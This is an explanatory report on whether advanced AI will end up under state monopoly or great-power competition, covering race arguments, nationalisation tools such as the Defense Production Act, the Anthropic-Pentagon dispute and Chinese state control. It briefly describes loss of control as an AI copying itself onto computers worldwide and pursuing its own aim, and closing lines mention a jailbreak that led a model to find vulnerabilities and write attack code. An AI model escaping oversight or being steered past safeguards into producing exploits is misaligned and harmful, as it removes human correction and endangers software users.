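# State monopoly and great-power competition over advanced AI

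## What is being compared

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build AI systems that would outperform people at almost all mental work. Whoever controlled such systems might gain great economic and military power, and scholars, officials and the companies themselves argue about who that would be. One possibility is a state monopoly, in which a single government controls the most powerful AI. The other is great-power competition, in which several states, and the companies based in them, develop rival systems. People disagree about which is more likely and which is more dangerous.

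One case illustrates most of the dispute. Suppose a government learns that a domestic company is close to building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and that a rival state is some months behind. The government could take the company over, so that neither thieves nor the company's own executives decide what happens to the system. It could leave the company in private hands and press it to hurry. It could slow the work down to make it safer and accept that the rival may catch up, or it could propose to the rival that both stop. It has only a few months to choose, and the rival may be making the same calculation.

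Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe roughly this choice in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Its decision-makers worry that some AI systems might go rogue, but believe they will lose catastrophically to China if they stop. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical commentary from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, calls the scenario "speculative science fiction". It is certainly speculative, but the idea of racing has also reached official documents. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025).

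### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. One such system could do the job of a tax adviser, a chemist or a programmer without being rebuilt for each. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, including literature. A system that designs excellent missiles but writes poor novels would not qualify, even though that weakness would matter little to a defence ministry. The paper acknowledges this and adds that some other level of ability may be the one that matters for power.

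Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Chess programs have played better than any person for about two decades, and a superintelligence would also have a similar lead in weapons design, codebreaking and persuasion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Nobody has built one, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody is certain it is possible.

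An intelligence explosion is rapid progress in which AI systems build better AI systems, each in less time than the last. Being "some months behind" can sound so alarming because, during an explosion, a gap of months could become a very large gap in ability. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. They also cite sceptics, who answer that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which take time.

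Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. An example would be a system that had copied itself onto computers around the world and kept pursuing an aim of its own. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer doesn't qualify, because its developer can retrain it or switch it off.

A great power is a state able to contest the international order by force, which here means chiefly the United States and China. Russia also qualifies because of its nuclear arsenal, although it does not lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman note that Russia might well see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* instead defines great powers as states that control whether and how AI gets built. It uses "middle powers" for states that have working industries and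 institutions but cannot develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

The last term comes from international relations. A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose the government in the opening case posts soldiers around the company's data centres, purely to prevent theft. Its rival sees a commercial project turning military and speeds up its own programme. The government then takes this as proof that it needed the soldiers.

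### Two kinds of monopoly

Discussions of an AI "monopoly" often conflate two kinds. A domestic monopoly exists when one government, rather than several companies, controls all frontier AI within its borders. An international monopoly exists when only one state has the most powerful AI. A country can have both, only one, or neither.

| | Only one state has it | Several states have it |
|---|---|---|
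| **One government controls it at home** | A government programme stands alone, as the American atomic bomb did from 1945 to 1949 | Government programmes face each other, as the American and Soviet ones did after 1949 |
| **Several companies control it at home** | Several American companies reach superintelligence while every other country is years behind (hypothetical) | American and Chinese companies compete at home and abroad, as they do with frontier AI in late 2026 |

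The history of the atomic bomb shows that a government's monopoly on a technology at home does little to stop other governments from competing. Private contractors did much of the work on the American bomb, but no company owned one or could have sold it. The Soviet Union still built its own, and Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the United States was the only nuclear power for just four years. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, even treats the Soviet arsenal as a response to the Manhattan Project and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The two governments, each with a complete monopoly at home, then competed in nuclear arms for decades.

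If the government in the opening case takes over its leading company and absorbs the others, it ends the contest among its own companies but not the one with the rival state. Through the security dilemma, it may even lead the rival to move faster. Anyone who says that nationalising AI would end "the race" therefore also needs to explain what the other country will do. Conversely, a country might keep superintelligence to itself for years, by getting there early and denying others the chips they need, while three or four of its companies still compete for customers.

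The table simplifies the possibilities and leaves out the case of a single company that pulls far ahead of everyone, including its own government. Segal takes this kind of possibility seriously in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, arguing that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or devise new weapons to seize power. Government control also varies in degree. A government that vets a company's staff, buys much of its output and can veto its releases has not nationalised it, but it would be odd to call the company independent.

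In late 2026, frontier AI is built mostly by private companies in the United States and China. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation, and compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024. By his figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are also companies. Graylin, who has worked in the technology business across both countries for 35 years, describes them as fighting one another for survival, though the state can direct them when it sees a critical interest.

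### What makes a competition a race

In this report, a race to superintelligence means rivals speeding up development, and accepting more risk, in order to reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a test based on motive, under which a state is racing if its actions on frontier AI are driven mainly by the wish to get there before others. Such a state will avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow those of its rivals.

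They also argue that a race needs a reachable goal. They say "there is no GDP race" because countries compare their national incomes every year, but no country ever wins. They think the only thing that could serve as a finish line for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Without it, the losers can catch up or band together, so coming second is disappointing but not disastrous.

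Ordinary commercial competition has no such line. Companies hurry and sometimes cut corners, but the company in second place still sells its product and may take the lead within months. Graylin cites 2025 data from the programming tool Cursor showing that the most-used model changed nearly every month. According to Mateusz, most public talk of an "AI race" before 2024 was at best ambiguous between this kind of rivalry and a contest for control of the world.

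An arms build-up is more dangerous than commerce, but it too can continue without a winner. Each side adds weapons to keep pace with the other, as happened for decades during the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a milder policy of keeping a general technological advantage over China. They took this to be the dominant policy in Washington at the end of 2024. A country can stay ahead in chips, drones and satellites indefinitely without staking anything on one decisive system.

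Countries also compete over adoption, or "diffusion". *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in defining diffusion as the widespread use of a new technology. A country does well in this contest if its factories, hospitals and ministries put AI to good use, whoever invented it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls this a "diffusion marathon" and contrasts it with a sprint to AGI. The comparison is imperfect because marathons end. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five simultaneous contests between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to bring it into national security organisations.

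These contests are hard to tell apart from outside, because one would expect to see huge new data centres in any of them. They differ in what the people paying for the data centres think they will gain by being first, and Chinese and American aims are disputed.

Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, says the answer depends on whether AI will be a weapon that eclipses even nuclear arms, and on whether the two countries' struggle is more like the Second World War or the Cold War. Being first with the bomb mattered enormously in 1945, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference afterwards. That seems right about whether the race is worth winning. But states act on what they believe, and two governments that wrongly believed the race had a finishing line would still compete to reach it. Mateusz considers that possibility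 and finds that both could end up worse off, with better weapons and stuck in a standoff like the nuclear one. Talk of a race may itself do harm, which is why *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race.

### The claims behind racing

The case for racing depends on three claims: states will recognise the stakes, the first state to build advanced AI can dominate, and the winner will control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman find two assumptions in the argument, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four, one of which is that AGI is feasible soon. The rest of the argument depends on that assumption, since nobody needs to hurry towards AGI that is fifty years away. Mateusz adds the claim that American dominance would be good. Anyone who recommends an American victory to the rest of the world needs that premise,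 though a government racing purely to protect itself does not.

The government in the opening case has reason to race only if it expects its rival to understand what superintelligence could do and to pursue it. If the rival's leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, or care mainly about factory robots, the government can take its time. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational, well informed, and put their own survival first. But a rival that well informed will also understand what it stands to lose, and it may intervene.

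The case for racing depends mostly on the claim that the first government to build superintelligence can dominate its rivals. If a rival builds its own six months later, and nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime, the first government has gained little more than a head start. Katzke and Futerman argue that the claim holds only if military capability leaps very fast rather than improving gradually, and the new system undermines the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Mateusz notes that it is easy to slip from saying that AI this powerful is possible in principle to saying that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort. Advocates of racing need the second, stronger claim, but usually leave both implicit.

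The last claim is that the winner will control what it builds. In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, a contest between two states can end in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both. Only someone who thinks the catastrophe fairly unlikely, or not so bad, can treat the race as a simple matter of winning and losing. The claim about control is also in tension with the claim about dominance. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system able to overcome a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that made it if it slipped out of control. The more powerful superintelligence is assumed to be, the more harm a loss of control would do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent advocate of racing, argues in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that a "healthy lead" lets the leader use some of it to get safety right. A lead of a few months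 may not be enough for that.

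## Would governments want to control the most powerful AI?

The government in the opening case could take over the company that is close to superintelligence. Many people who write about AI expect that almost any government would. Their argument has four premises:

1. Officials will come to see advanced AI as decisive for national security.
2. Private companies cannot protect it from theft, and the state cannot trust them to command it.
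3. The state has the legal power and the competence to take control.
4. Control serves the state better than buying access.

The argument predicts what governments will do, so someone who dreads a state monopoly can still accept all of it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known argument that governments would want control is in *IV. The Project*, part of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks that letting a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb, and that the US government will agree once the technology looks real.

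He predicted that by 2025 or 2026, AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI hacking critical systems, officials would start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Between late 2026 and 2028, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. An intelligence explosion would be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

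As of December 2026, Aschenbrenner looks more or less right about the alarm, but so far it has mostly led to calls for restraint rather than the crash programme he expected. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes how Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, which is close to the demonstration he had in mind. But the companies have not merged. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios report, says that several of their leaders called on 30 November for limits on their own industry, and that a similar appeal eleven weeks earlier had produced no new laws. Aschenbrenner's window runs until 2028, so he may still turn out to be right about the response.

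In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period has ended, but outsiders can hardly check the prediction because successful spying usually leaves no public record. The Cairo Review says only that Chinese actors may have gained some access to Mythos's capabilities.

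Fortune (2025) compares the purpose of Aschenbrenner's essay with that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", the diplomatic dispatch that warned Washington about the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner was trying to warn people as well as to forecast, which is a reason to be a little wary when he calls the outcome inevitable.

### Will officials see AI as decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is how governments have behaved before. In early March 2020 many American officials still dismissed COVID-19, but within weeks Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national income to deal with it. Officials were similarly slow to act on the atomic bomb until most of the relevant scientists believed it could be built. In both cases the government acted late and clumsily, but on an enormous scale.

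The COVID comparison is imperfect because the danger from AI may stay ambiguous for longer. Anyone could see that hospitals were filling up, but experts may disagree about what a given AI demonstration means. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and expect it to be a general-purpose technology, valuable in many fields. Their opinion carries some weight here because the premise is about what officials will come to believe, and Martell was the US Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

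Officials who see the stakes may still disagree about what to do. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the state to own the companies. Both believe the technology is extraordinarily dangerous, which gives a government a reason to intervene but not necessarily to build the technology itself.

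Another objection is that officials will understand too late. By the time an AI alarms everyone, the methods, published models and computing power might have spread so widely that control is pointless. A government that seized the leading company would then gain perhaps a year before others caught up.

One decent reply is that AI that can do many ordinary jobs may arrive well before AI that can do AI research, in which case the economic shock would give governments a few years' warning. Another is that if the most advanced training runs cost $100 billion or more, they will need data centres and power supplies that no company can hide. A government could take control of those even if it had ignored the theory. Both replies fail if a cheap training run turns out to be enough to produce the most advanced AI.

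In late 2026, it no longer seems very plausible that Washington hasn't noticed what is at stake, because the companies have said publicly what they fear. If the government still fails to take control, disagreement about what to do is a more likely explanation than ignorance.

### Can companies guard it and command it?

The theft argument concerns a model's weights, the numbers produced during training. Anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company can stop Chinese intelligence from stealing them once it makes doing so its top priority. Guarding the weights would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work in rooms built for handling secrets, and physical protection of the data centres, and only a government can provide some of these measures.

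This argument makes a good case that companies need the state's help, but a weaker one for a state takeover, since defence contractors already employ vetted staff at guarded sites and are still owned by their shareholders. Aschenbrenner himself writes of "extensive cooperation" with the intelligence agencies.

He also thinks a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. Voters and courts have centuries of practice in restraining armies, he argues, whereas the governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days. Whether or not a government deserves more trust than an AI company, officials are likely to think it does.

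Some AI companies now partly support government control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases, and Ya Libnan reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. That makes government intervention politically easier. But Amodei asked for audits, embedded evaluators and a legal veto, all of which a government could introduce without taking ownership of any company.

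### Does the state have the power?

American discussion centres on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government can put its order at the front of a company's queue, which for an AI company means using the same model as everyone else, only sooner. The government may also compel a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities, as it did when it rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War. It can also demand information, a power the Biden administration used to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

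Officials routinely use the Defense Production Act to have government orders filled before others. The Act's powers to compel contracts and allocate goods are broader as written, but courts have hardly tested them. Courts nearly got the chance in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

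The legal answer depends on whether the government is asking for something the company already makes. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government demanded Claude without those terms, it could argue that it wanted the same product under a different contract, and Anthropic could argue that it doesn't sell such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's wording on allocation arguably favours the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like ordering a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly authorise. Forced retraining might also breach Anthropic's right to free speech, if training a model counts as an editorial choice.

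Courts also have reason to resist under the "major questions" doctrine, which makes them sceptical when the executive finds vast powers in vague wording. The Supreme Court had just used it against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The administration dropped its threat to use the Act within days, as Lawfare reported, and moved instead to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the Act remained untested.

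The term "national defense" in the Defense Production Act doesn't restrain a president much. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the definition, and in October 2026 Trump applied the Act to oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A more real limit is that the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately renewed it for months at a time. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives an expiry date of 30 September 2026, while Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, gives a later one in December. Renewal appears to have support from both parties, since a House committee approved a bill to renew and amend the Act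 by 41 votes to none, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

The government has other tools:

- **Classification** lets it decide who may see information that it owns, pays for or controls. Research that a company does with its own money mostly falls outside this. Nuclear weapons are the great exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes design information secret from the moment anyone produces it. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but it would have to define which of the many ideas in a commercial field were too dangerous to share.
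- **Export controls** let it demand a licence before a company sends chips, software or technical knowledge abroad, or shares some of them with foreign nationals at home. They can cut off a foreign customer, but they don't tell an American company what to train for Americans. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that they can't stop frontier AI from spreading in any case.
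- **Emergency powers** let a president who has declared a national emergency block many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. How far such laws stretch beyond that is exactly what the tariff case was about.

None of these makes the government the owner of a company. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A full takeover would therefore probably need an act of Congress, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the shareholders of some of the most valuable companies in the world.

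In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier AI company, argues that a frightened Congress could pass that act quickly, and that the present text of the law matters less than the state's ability to rewrite it. jhallard worries more about what would happen next, because such companies are "fickle and temperamental beasts", unlike the steel foundries that the Defense Production Act was written for. The state can seize a data centre, but not the judgement of a few hundred researchers who may resign.

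Aschenbrenner isn't confident about the state's competence either, but his prediction doesn't really depend on it. Competence matters much more to whether a government's attempt to take control works than to whether it makes one. A government will try if its officials think they can manage the technology, or if they think everyone else would manage it worse.

### Why not just buy it?

States do not usually control the technologies that their armies depend on. Armies need electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but private companies supply most of these, and the armed forces are often not the largest customer. Governments keep their secrets near the end of the production process. A rival may know how to generate electricity and still be unable to build a stealth bomber, because it lacks the specific engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that governments oversee so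 much of their production.

AI may be more like electricity than like a bomb, because the same model can help both an accountant and a defence ministry. It becomes useful to the ministry when someone connects it to secret data, special tools and military plans, which ministries already know how to guard. If advanced AI turns out this way, a government has no more need to own the AI companies than to own the power stations.

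The best reply is that the final steps, such as attaching tools to a model, take a small company only a few engineers and a few months. Training the model is far harder for rivals because it takes an enormous number of advanced chips. In this respect the model resembles enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient of a bomb to obtain. The model would therefore be the thing most worth guarding, and a thief could copy it whole.

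Anthropic's Mythos is evidence for both sides. It is a general model that turned out to be very good at finding vulnerabilities, which suggests that general models need little further development, at least for hacking. But The Cairo Review reports that the National Security Agency uses it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The American government got access to a very sensitive capability without owning the company. The case for control would be stronger with a superintelligence that could design a weapon, plan its use and run the factory.

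A company that sells AI to the government can also refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. By then, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for at least some work, so the government could buy from them instead. It would lose that option if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, so competition among companies reduces the government's need to control any of them.

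### Would a takeover slow the work down?

A government that wants the best AI may hesitate to disturb the companies that make it. Merging them would end their rivalry, which pushes them to try different approaches. Secrecy would stop researchers from learning from one another. Chessen and Martell think that trying to lock up AGI knowledge would probably fail and would stifle American progress. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every technological revolution has brought demands for central control like today's. Because such demands are so common, they are poor evidence that a takeover is coming.

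Advocates of a national project answer that it could pool the chips, money and researchers that rival companies now divide. They also point to Boeing, which built bombers for the American military and then used what it had learnt to build airliners. A government may also prefer a slower project that keeps its secrets if China could steal each advance from a faster one as it happens.

Chessen and Martell favour a large federal programme modelled on Apollo, the public, civilian effort that put people on the Moon, so their objection is narrower than it first appears. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of national income a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Secrecy and forced mergers are therefore a bigger worry than state money and direction, which need not slow progress.

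### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation is a middle course between leaving AI companies alone and seizing them. A government gradually gains control through many partial measures, which range from ordinary regulation to something very close to ownership. Proponents of the idea expect the US government to increase its control step by step, as each new security problem arises.

| Area | Lighter levers | Heavier levers | Precedent |
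|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Reporting duties; inspectors inside the company | Seats on the board; approval of executives | Mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Development and release | Reports on large training runs; licences for certain uses | Permission before training; a ban on some research | Licensing of medicines |
| Computing power | A register of chips | Central allocation, or public ownership of data centres | Korean War rationing of metals |
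| Staff and secrets | Security clearances | Travel limits; government employment of key researchers | Secrecy rules for stealth aircraft |
| Ownership | A minority stake, or a "golden share" with a veto | A majority stake; full purchase | General Motors, 2009 |

Proponents regard full seizure as a last resort because it would be difficult and expensive and would add little security. The companies are worth enormous sums, and some, such as Google, have built AI into the rest of their business, so a government couldn't easily separate the part it wanted. Shareholders would fight in court, and officials would risk seriously damaging the industry that gives the country its lead. A state that already vets the staff, guards the weights and approves each release would have most of the security it wanted. A seizure might also be confined to one company. For example, a government might buy a biotechnology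 firm whose AI could design new pathogens and forbid everyone else to do similar work.

Governments could take much of this control informally. In the United States, a few officials might visit each company, ask to be kept up to date, and hint that the company would not like it if Congress got involved. Existing laws on military technology would make the request hard to refuse, even if nobody was sure how a court would rule on them.

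The Cairo Review expects something similar in the United States. The government would first learn what the companies are doing, then attach conditions to training and release, and then draw the companies into classified work. Formal nationalisation would become a serious option only if all of these steps failed or there was a crisis. The crisis might be a model with an obviously dangerous capability, a major training run that officials discovered too late, or a Chinese breakthrough. Heavy military reliance on a model could have the same effect more gradually.

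Soft nationalisation is loosely defined. If every new rule counts, the prediction that it will happen can hardly fail. Banks and drug companies also file reports and receive inspectors, yet they are not generally considered nationalised. A stricter definition would require that the government can overrule the company on which models to train, who may use them and when to release them.

Aschenbrenner disagrees with proponents of soft nationalisation less than the label "Manhattan Project" suggests. Like them, he doesn't expect "literal nationalization", and imagines a joint venture or a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin. But he expects the leading companies to merge into one effort, while proponents of soft nationalisation expect them to stay separate. Even if the companies stayed separate, a government with a veto over all of them could have a domestic monopoly.

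The US government may also be growing less reluctant to own companies. It has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, Trump has shown interest in stakes in AI companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes a distinctly American form of state capitalism taking shape. However, a minority stake would give the government far less than control of a company.

### How the argument changes for China

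The premise that the state has the legal power to control AI is the least contested one in Beijing, though it is the most contested in Washington. The Chinese state can already shape a company's behaviour through Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, data rules and the allocation of computing power, which the Cairo Review calls "state steering". A Chinese developer that publicly limited what the army may do with its model could hardly expect those limits to hold.

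The Cairo Review argues that Beijing is more likely to take over its AI companies later rather than sooner, because a government that can already get companies to do what it wants has less to gain from owning them. It also has something to lose, since Chinese developers depend on talented young engineers, open research and fierce competition. A state laboratory that drove away its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to chips. Chinese policy also favours spreading AI through industry and public services, which is hard to do from inside a secret weapons programme.

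Beijing might still take harder measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if a model caused a political or security disaster, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licences, more party officials inside the company and compulsory access for the state. It might also act if it had evidence that an American company had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a private company's values override national security. If the United States took over its AI companies, Beijing would have a much stronger reason to do the same.

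## How far the American and Chinese governments have taken control

By December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had taken over a leading AI company. Both had gained some control over their countries' developers, but it is hard to tell how much, because news reports can present a court ruling, a voluntary promise and a president's passing remark in the same way. Control also takes several forms. A government may own shares in a developer, direct its research, use its models on special terms, stop it from releasing them, or keep others from having them.

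### Ownership

The US government owns stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It has committed about $10 billion, most of it to Intel. In August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign over his past ties to China. Trump then suggested that Intel give the government a tenth of its shares, and the chief executive agreed. But the government took no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008, but it did not approve these investments.

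The American government has only discussed taking stakes in AI developers. On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July, reports emerged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering the government 5 percent of his company. He suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund, so that the public would share in the industry's growth. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by then, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). No deal with any of the three had become public by early December.

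Altman's proposal would do more for the public finances than for government control, because a 5 percent shareholder collects dividends but can be outvoted. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel is a better model for control because it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters.

Governments can also influence companies they own no part of. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct. The board allegedly acted under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Trump has since said it is "probably not too late" for the government to buy a stake in Nvidia too. If the lobbying changed the board's mind, the government helped decide, without spending anything, who runs the world's most important AI chip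 company.

In China, some of the state's smallest holdings may give it the most say. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Local governments make more ordinary investments. Within a few weeks in early 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, which develops large language models. The national government also launched a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI investment fund that January. But DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, emerged without state ownership. High-Flyer, a private hedge fund, paid for its early models.

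### Direction of research

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but has no spending power, made the proposal that sounds most like a takeover when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority for supplies. The government would have become a very large customer, but the companies would have stayed in private hands. Congress has not set up such a programme.

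Trump's Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, also invites comparison with the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' data and supercomputers so that scientists can use AI in their research, with AI companies as partners. The mission gives the government some influence over what AI is used for, but hardly any over which frontier model OpenAI or Google trains next.

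China's government intervenes more than America's in how companies work. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. Officials could evidently press a private developer to change its most important input, and the attempt delayed DeepSeek somewhat. When the change didn't work, they gave way, or at least did not stop DeepSeek from switching back.

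The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published the same month, mostly concerns the use of AI and sets targets for how widely people and businesses should adopt it by 2027 and 2030. Neither government has publicly ordered a company to build superintelligence or told one which methods to try.

### Access for the armed forces

The American government has pushed hardest for access to models on its own terms. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act and then turned to procurement law.

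On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, reportedly the first time the government had publicly applied that label to an American company. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

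Two courts then reached different results because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One law applies when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under that law, since Anthropic had only been enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith. The other law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that Anthropic had done this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, which left the exclusion in place.

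The appeals court's interpretation seems very broad, because almost any software company decides what its product will and won't do. The National Law Review notes that even ordinary software updates could count as manipulation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions it disliked. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served presidents of both parties, urged the court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had made his decision first and found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

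Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) calls a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

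Winning would not give the government the access it wanted, because the ban lets the Pentagon reject Claude but doesn't force Anthropic to supply a version without the limits. The ban hasn't crippled the company either, and its valuation has reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The Pentagon also remains interested in Anthropic's Mythos model, which its National Security Agency uses. A start-up that depended on military contracts would find such a ban much harder to survive, and might drop its own limits before anyone threatened it.

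China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so an AI developer would have little legal basis for refusing a request. Outsiders cannot easily find out how often officials make such requests, because neither side has much reason to publicise them. The Chinese government has broader legal access than the American government, but there is much less public evidence of how it uses that access.

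### Stopping a release

In June 2026, export controls, which apply to foreigners, also affected Anthropic's American customers. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack.

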